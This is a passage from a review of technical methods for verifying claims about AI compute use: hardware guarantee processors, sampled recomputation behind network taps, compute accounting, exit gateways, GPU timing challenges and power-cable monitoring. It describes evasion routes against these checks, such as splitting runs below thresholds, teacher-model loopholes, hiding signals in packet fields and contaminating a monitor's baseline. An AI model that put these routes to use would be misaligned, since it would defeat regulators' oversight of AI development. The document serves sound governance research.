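Other proposals call for new hardware. Three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would check claims about the AI chip's work and sign and encrypt its reports, much as existing confidential-computing systems do.

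Petrie and Aarne include trusted execution environments (TEEs) among seven technical options and say TEEs provide hardware-backed assurance that a machine is configured as its owner claims. But they also write that firmware or software changes, the quickest to deploy, rely on "the limited hardware security that is already on devices". Using today's confidential-computing mode for oversight would have the same limitation. Secure boot, in particular, does not fully resist physical attacks.

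Their preferred design places the guarantee processor in the path of the data that enters and leaves the AI chip, for example by replacing the network card. The overseer then no longer has to trust what the AI chip reports about itself, as it does with H100 attestation. If the overseer only wants to check past behaviour, a case that reveals tampering is enough physical protection. Enforcing a promise about future use would require a case that also permanently disables the chip when someone tries to break in, because an owner that openly abandoned the promise wouldn't care about a broken seal.

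A serious objection is the time needed to build the processor into new chips and replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to build it in, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. Had the work begun when they published in April 2025, the new chips would have replaced the older ones in frontier development between about 2029 and 2033, but their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. Adding parts to existing servers would be faster. One way is to let a separate device read the GPU's memory directly, but confidential-computing mode currently blocks this, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode.

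Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. They guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent normally, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent with high-level political support.

It is hard to make a guarantee processor that both sides trust. Open designs help, but each side must also believe that the finished chip matches the design. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a flaw by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore advises the field to give mutually trusted chips a much lower priority.

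Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state could plant weaknesses if it took part in the design. They argue that the system, with help from random inspections and intelligence services, only has to make the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the gains. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they cite as a precedent, is a poor one because it has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a member.

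Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the most distinctive advantages of such guarantees in international governance, where a trusted manufacturer is also hardest to find. The design is easier to adopt domestically because a regulator could approve a manufacturer itself, but a domestic regulator also needs the design less. It would benefit most if it wanted to enforce limits automatically, for instance by requiring chips to renew their licences periodically.

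### Repeating a sample of the work

Cankaya's alternative does without any chip that both sides trust. The owner's servers do their work as usual, and the overseer checks a random sample afterwards:

1. Small devices called network taps sit on the links into each group of servers. They hash the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building.
2. The owner stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
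3. The overseer later picks some hashes at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers in the same data center.
4. At least three computers, chosen respectively by the owner, the overseer and a third party, compare the data with the hashes and repeat the computation.
5. A verdict leaves the isolated area only if all the computers agree.

Glass splitters copy everything the taps send, so the owner can confirm that the taps send only hashes. Both sides must trust the splitters and a few other simple optical parts, which they can inspect, but neither has to trust the other's processors.

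It takes few checks to find hidden work. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula for Ge and colleagues' spot checks, where p is now the share of records that are false and n is the number of random checks. Suppose a developer with 100,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations per second, hides 10^24 operations over four months, about 0.1 percent of its work. Three thousand checks, or 25 a day, would have a roughly 95 percent chance of finding some of it. This assumes that the checks fall on the work in proportion to its size, that a false record always fails its check, and that all the work passes through the taps.

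Critics of recomputation have focused on the second assumption, because GPUs do not reliably give the same answer twice, as Aguirre and Millet noted of training. Ge and colleagues' enclave had the same problem because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers, so it had to accept a margin of error for honest runs to pass. Here, a dishonest owner could use such a margin to smuggle information out through the tap.

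Cankaya proposes recording whatever determines the order of calculations: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the software divides the model among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size. The owner must also avoid calculations whose order depends on which process finishes first. When a company serves a model to users, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the record is short. With this record, an emulator can reproduce the same rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

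That is encouraging, but the model is small and Cankaya has not optimised the emulator for speed. The number of samples the overseer wants mostly determines how much slower than the original a replay could be. Training is also harder to cover, because the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or read the very fast links between its GPUs. Cankaya lists the feasibility of tapping those links as an open question.

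Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take one GPU 28 days, which a large developer could afford. But these proofs work on whole numbers, and nobody has yet reproduced a GPU's exact rounding in such a proof.

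A domestic regulator could adopt the sampling without the rest of the system. It could rerun the selected jobs on one machine it trusts, or in an enclave, to check the developer's records without relying on the developer's GPUs. It would still need some assurance that the records were complete.

For rival states, the full design avoids the problem of the chip maker's keys but requires a lot of physical security. Guards or cameras would have to watch everyone who entered, sensors would have to look for radio and sound signals that bypassed the taps, and filters would have to stop data from leaking through the power lines. Cankaya wants all this to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. The paper is a working draft, and some parts of the design do not exist yet, such as a fixed-circuit device that removes hidden signals from network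 traffic.

The two governments would also have to agree on what to do when a check fails. A wrong hash could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Treating every fault as a violation would make the agreement collapse, but excusing every mismatch as a fault would make cheating safe. Cankaya proposes that they test the system in advance to learn its usual errors and agree on steps for investigating the rest, but leaves those steps for others to work out.

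## Which governance claims has no demonstration covered?

Even an overseer who trusted every chip, key and verifier would have to match the evidence to a rule, and rules on AI ask for more than a signed result from one machine. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules that cover thousands of AI chips over several months. An overseer would have to confirm four things:

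- the developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims;
- those models, data and code have the properties the rule requires, such as a test score below a limit;
- the known data centers did no other work;
- nobody has hidden data centers or scattered chips that could break the rule.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo gives examples of governance claims. A company might claim that its GPUs only serve models and never train them, that a served model has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

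The table below lists governance claims and whether an attestation prototype has demonstrated each one. "Shown" means that a prototype produced evidence an outsider could check. "Shown in part" means that a prototype did so for a smaller or weaker version of the claim. "Not shown" means that no attestation prototype has published such evidence.

| Claim | Closest prototype | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
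| This GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware | NVIDIA's attestation service | Shown | Verifiers check this routinely, though they depend on NVIDIA's keys and reference values |
| This program got this result from this file | CACTEE | Shown | The certificates contain hashes of the program, inputs and outputs, for small public assets |
| Customers get the model that passed the test | *Attestable Audits* | Shown in part | The design links each answer to the audited model, but the researchers measured only the audit |
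| Training took fewer than 10^25 operations | AICert | Shown in part | The certificate has a count for one small fine-tuning job |
| Pre-training followed the declared rules | AICert, Ge and colleagues | Not shown | Both covered fine-tuning only |
| The declared GPUs did no undeclared work | Lucid Computing's test site | Not shown | The tests have no published results |
| There are no undeclared GPUs | none | Not shown | A hidden GPU produces no reports |

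The claim about customers is probably the closest to being fully demonstrated. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes it as technically tractable to prove which version of a model is running. It also describes such proof as commercially useful, since developers themselves want to know if an insider has tampered with their models. According to the summary, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights.

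Even if the hash of the weights matched, the system could still differ, because a company could put different hidden instructions before each user's message unless the measurement covered them too.

Pre-training, in which a model learns from scratch on a very large body of data, is much further from being demonstrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists proof of learning, which needs no enclave, among the methods that still need research. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at its start and checks that this leads to the copy saved at its end. This could show that the recorded steps produced the model, but not that the developer trained nothing else on the same GPUs.

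### Ten thousand GPUs for a month

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a possible systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. With n GPUs, the run therefore takes

t = 10^25 / (n · 4 × 10^14) seconds.

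| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Prototypes of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 800 years | the 2024 pilot, the Gemini tests |
| 8 | about 100 years | the GLM-5.1 trial, Asad and Grunseid's training tests |
| 16 | about 50 years | Lucid Computing's planned test site |
| 10,000 | about 29 days | none |

If Lucid's sixteen GPUs trained continuously for all 18 months of the project, they would perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Asad and Grunseid used B200s, which are faster than H100s, but eight of them would still need decades to reach it.

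A run on 10,000 GPUs also poses a different kind of problem because it uses about 1,250 servers, and each can attest only to its own software. The overseer would need to know which servers worked on the same model, add up their counts, and allow for servers that broke down and work that the developer repeated after a crash.

If each training run is counted separately, a developer could break the rule while every report was true. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. A developer could report the same training as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations. None of them would reach a threshold of 10^23, even with a perfect certificate for each run.

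A count of training operations can also miss the training of earlier models. AICert's count left out the training of TinyLlama, the model it started from, and a large developer could make the same omission on purpose. Ansari lists several loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. In one, a developer trains a "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a second model below the threshold. The second model's certificate would have to include the teacher's operations, and no prototype has tried to trace a model's ancestry back to a teacher.

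### Proving that nothing else ran

Attestation reports alone can't show that a rule against undeclared training was followed. A valid report establishes that a certain GPU was in a certain state at one time, and with a CPU report it can also establish that a certain program ran. But the rule covers every GPU at every hour, and valid reports don't rule out training on other GPUs or at other times, just as a hundred genuine receipts don't prove that a shop made only a hundred sales. More reports don't help unless the overseer knows how many there should be.

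Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to turn many positive reports into a negative claim, which they call compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the overseer checks the register, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. If N GPUs are available for T hours and the overseer has verified jobs that used h₁, h₂ and so on GPU-hours, the unexplained time is

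U = N·T − (h₁ + h₂ + …),

and the hidden work can't exceed U times the number of operations that one GPU can do in an hour.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and the rule forbids any undeclared run of 10^25 operations in a year. The GPUs provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, and the forbidden run needs 6.9 million at 40 percent of peak speed. To rule out such a run, the overseer must account for more than 92 percent of all GPU time. If hidden work could run at full speed, the share rises to about 97 percent, or 99.7 percent for a data center with 100,000 GPUs. Idle hours count as unexplained unless the developer can prove that the GPUs were idle, and none of the prototypes tried to prove this.

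To do this with attestation, the overseer would need a full inventory, continuous reports and a count that nobody can reset.

No demonstration has covered a full inventory of GPUs. To take one, an overseer would compare a list of the GPUs' certificates with the manufacturer's sales records and an on-site count, then expect every chip on the list to respond. A GPU that stopped responding would need an explanation, such as a repair record.

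No prototype has published an unbroken sequence of reports showing that an approved program ran without interruption. After obtaining a report on the approved program at nine o'clock, a developer could run something else until ten and then reload the approved program. One remedy is for the program to create a signing key when it starts, keep the key only in the enclave's memory, and sign a short message every minute confirming that its session with the GPU is still open. A restart would destroy the key, so a new key would reveal an interruption. This would work only if the GPU belonged entirely to that program's virtual machine. Lucid Computing's chain of receipts is the closest plan to this.

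No demonstration has shown a count that nobody can reset. If the program saves its running total to disk, the developer can restore last week's copy. An overseer could easily prevent this by keeping the latest total itself and rejecting any smaller one. The count would still include only work that passed through the approved program. The H100 has hardware counters for operations, but Ansari notes that they are meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. The protected mode also switches them off.

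A meter built into the chip would be better, but no working version exists. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had such a meter.

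### Watching the exits

An overseer could instead try to make undeclared work useless. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every line between a data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes all traffic for later checks, as the taps do in Cankaya's plan for repeating a sample of the work. A developer could train a model in secret but could not send the weights out without leaving a record.

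The hard part is preventing hidden messages. A sender can fill some fields of a network packet, such as the port number, almost freely, and could hide a message in them. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could also hide a message in them, so the owner and the overseer each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

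Cankaya and colleagues haven't built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Separately, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of taps at a data center's edge would be below 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center. These taps could miss a secretly trained model that stays in the building and helps with the company's own research. In later work, Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover taps on the traffic between servers, which could detect the training itself.

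Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler limit on the links. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection is enough to serve text but far too slow for groups to exchange gradients. A single group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations. They think small changes to existing equipment would be enough, with inspectors on site but no access to the developer's code.

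Training methods that need less communication between machines weaken this idea. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, and one project's machines synchronised only every 38 minutes. It isn't clear whether such methods can scale to the largest models, but a limit that was safe in 2024 could well be too loose a few years later.

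### GPUs that nobody declares

Attestation can't find a GPU whose owner keeps it off the network. At best, it can use the chip's certificate to identify it after someone has found it by other means. Cankaya and colleagues put hidden computing outside the scope of their gateway.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few factories make advanced chips, and hidden data centers may be hard to detect. Several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one run. By the formula above, even one such site could reach 10^25 operations in about 58 days, so an overseer couldn't ignore it.

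Inspectors could count the chips at the factory or on delivery and use cameras to check that they stay in place. This is possible now, but it requires access and misses chips that went missing before counting began. For these, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. They consider these methods relatively simple and well established, but can't say how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people know about the missing chips and how loyal they are.

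### Challenges to the GPU's memory and speed

Some researchers have tried to learn what a GPU is doing without relying on anything it signs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, measured how long a GPU took to solve four kinds of puzzle. Three of them keep the processor busy with hashing, long chains of multiplications that must happen in order, or large matrix multiplications. A GPU that is also running a language model solves the puzzle more slowly.

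The fourth puzzle tests memory. The checker first fills most of the GPU's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a random number, and the GPU has to return a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, fetching it takes longer.

On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of challenge data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds over 550 tests, which is easy to detect. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the data out of the GPU, which made the model detectable from the timing. Between checks, the memory test had almost no effect on speed or power use, whereas the other puzzles had to run continuously and noticeably slowed a legitimate model.

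The result is most useful for a GPU that the owner claims is idle, which attestation doesn't establish. With 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes full, a small model could still run in the other 20. A GPU doing declared work has little room for challenge data. Monfared and colleagues also did not set thresholds or measure false alarms and misses. They accept that, without a signature, another GPU of the same model could answer in the first one's place, but an overseer checking an inventory could not accept this.

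### Listening to the power cable

The best evidence so far on hidden training comes from an ordinary electrical sensor. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the auxiliary power cable of one H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours at about 200,000 readings per second.

Kimpson first recorded only permitted work: a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and the GPU at rest. Software learned what these recordings looked like in five-second pieces, without any examples of training, and scored how unusual each new piece was. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive pieces scored above a threshold.

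Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, between stretches of ordinary text generation. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9 percent of the pieces in which training was disguised in other ways, such as by irregular timing or a lower power limit.

There was one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The half-hour of text generation produced no alarms, but it was so short that the true rate during text generation could be as high as six per hour.

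The recording of permitted work is the easiest thing to attack, because the owner controls the GPU while the overseer makes the recording. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of the pieces in a separate recording would exceed it. If training makes up 5 percent of that recording, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 18 pieces of training, or 90 seconds, to 340 pieces of permitted work completely hid the hardest case, and the monitor raised no alarm.

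Kimpson recommends that a verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days and periodically test the monitor with known training. Attestation could help with witnessing the recording, since an enclave could prove which program the GPU was running while the probe recorded. Nobody has published a trial that combines attestation with the probe.

An alarm shows only that the work differed from the declaration. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during scientific computing unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

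Earlier studies trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97 percent accuracy from a GPU's electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent from the chip's own readings on nine types of GPU. But when Rahman and Tajdari diluted a light form of fine-tuning to disguise it, detection fell to 43 percent. Kimpson's experiment did not test dilution, used a model of only 168 million parameters, and included no disguises that adapted to the monitor, as a determined developer's would.

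### Why the readiness ratings differ

Several reviews have judged how soon such methods could be used, and they seem to disagree about enclaves.

| Source | What it rates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | testing a model in an enclave | simple versions likely soon, perhaps not secure enough against states |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | security features in AI chips as evidence for a treaty | states could probably evade them without substantial further research |
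| Ansari, April 2026 | enclaves that attest a workload to a regulator | needs research |
| Ansari, April 2026 | attestation with today's commercial enclaves | near-term |
| *Beyond Training*, September 2026 | enclaves that attest a model's answers to users | near-term |
| Amodo's status report, as Lucid Computing relays it | repeating a sample of the work | algorithms well advanced, most of the practical system "not on track" |

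*Beyond Training* (2026) attributes the delay to commercial decisions, because cloud companies already sell the enclaves. Google offers confidential virtual machines, for example, but customers who call Gemini through Vertex AI don't get the enclave's protection or evidence.

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources consider different tasks. *Beyond Training* covers one model answering requests, which can fit on a single server. Ansari considers a regulator who wants proof of the total computing or the data used in a training run, when the developer has physical access to the chips. On Ansari's scale, "near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" methods lack a working prototype. The second label is fair for a frontier training run but too harsh for safety tests, since the 2024 pilot had already run one on an H100 in an enclave.

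Ansari also relies on an older source for the claim that protected GPUs can't work together. The GLM-5.1 trial and the tests on eight B200s have made that claim outdated. But the AViD summary, from about the same time, still finds current enclaves mostly unsuitable for training or serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

The ratings agree more closely on training. Ansari puts on-chip meters and proof of training in the research stage, and the AViD summary leaves evidence of the amount of computing to future work. Scher and Thiergart expected most verification methods to need years of research, but argued that physical access can often replace missing technology.

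Amodo's status report concerns recomputation, which needs no attestation from the owner's GPUs. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of H200s. According to Lucid, Amodo rates the security of the trusted servers, the installation of network taps, physical security and reporting as not on track, and reports that adversarial testing has not started. Lucid has a reason to stress the lack of testing because it is seeking interest in a test site that would fill this gap, but the attestation prototypes have also had very little adversarial testing.

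### What regulators have accepted

No published account of the prototypes mentions a regulator that accepted a GPU's attestation as evidence of compliance. Ansari's review found that rules and programmes in the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

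The American rule came closest to providing a second source. An executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report on computing clusters that had fast enough networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable for administrators, but nobody tested whether a company with something to hide would report accurately.

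Government bodies have taken part in trials. Staff from the UK's institute joined the 2024 pilot, and Singapore's institute used an enclave to test Gemini. Both took part as evaluators that wanted to keep their questions private, and neither was deciding whether a developer had obeyed a law. The requirement that some foreign customers install Fleet Intelligence comes from NVIDIA itself, although the company presents it as a help with export compliance.

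Before accepting attestation, a regulator would have to specify which verifier it trusts, which software measurements it approves, how often a server must report and what happens when a report is missing. In the trials so far, the participants settled such questions among themselves.
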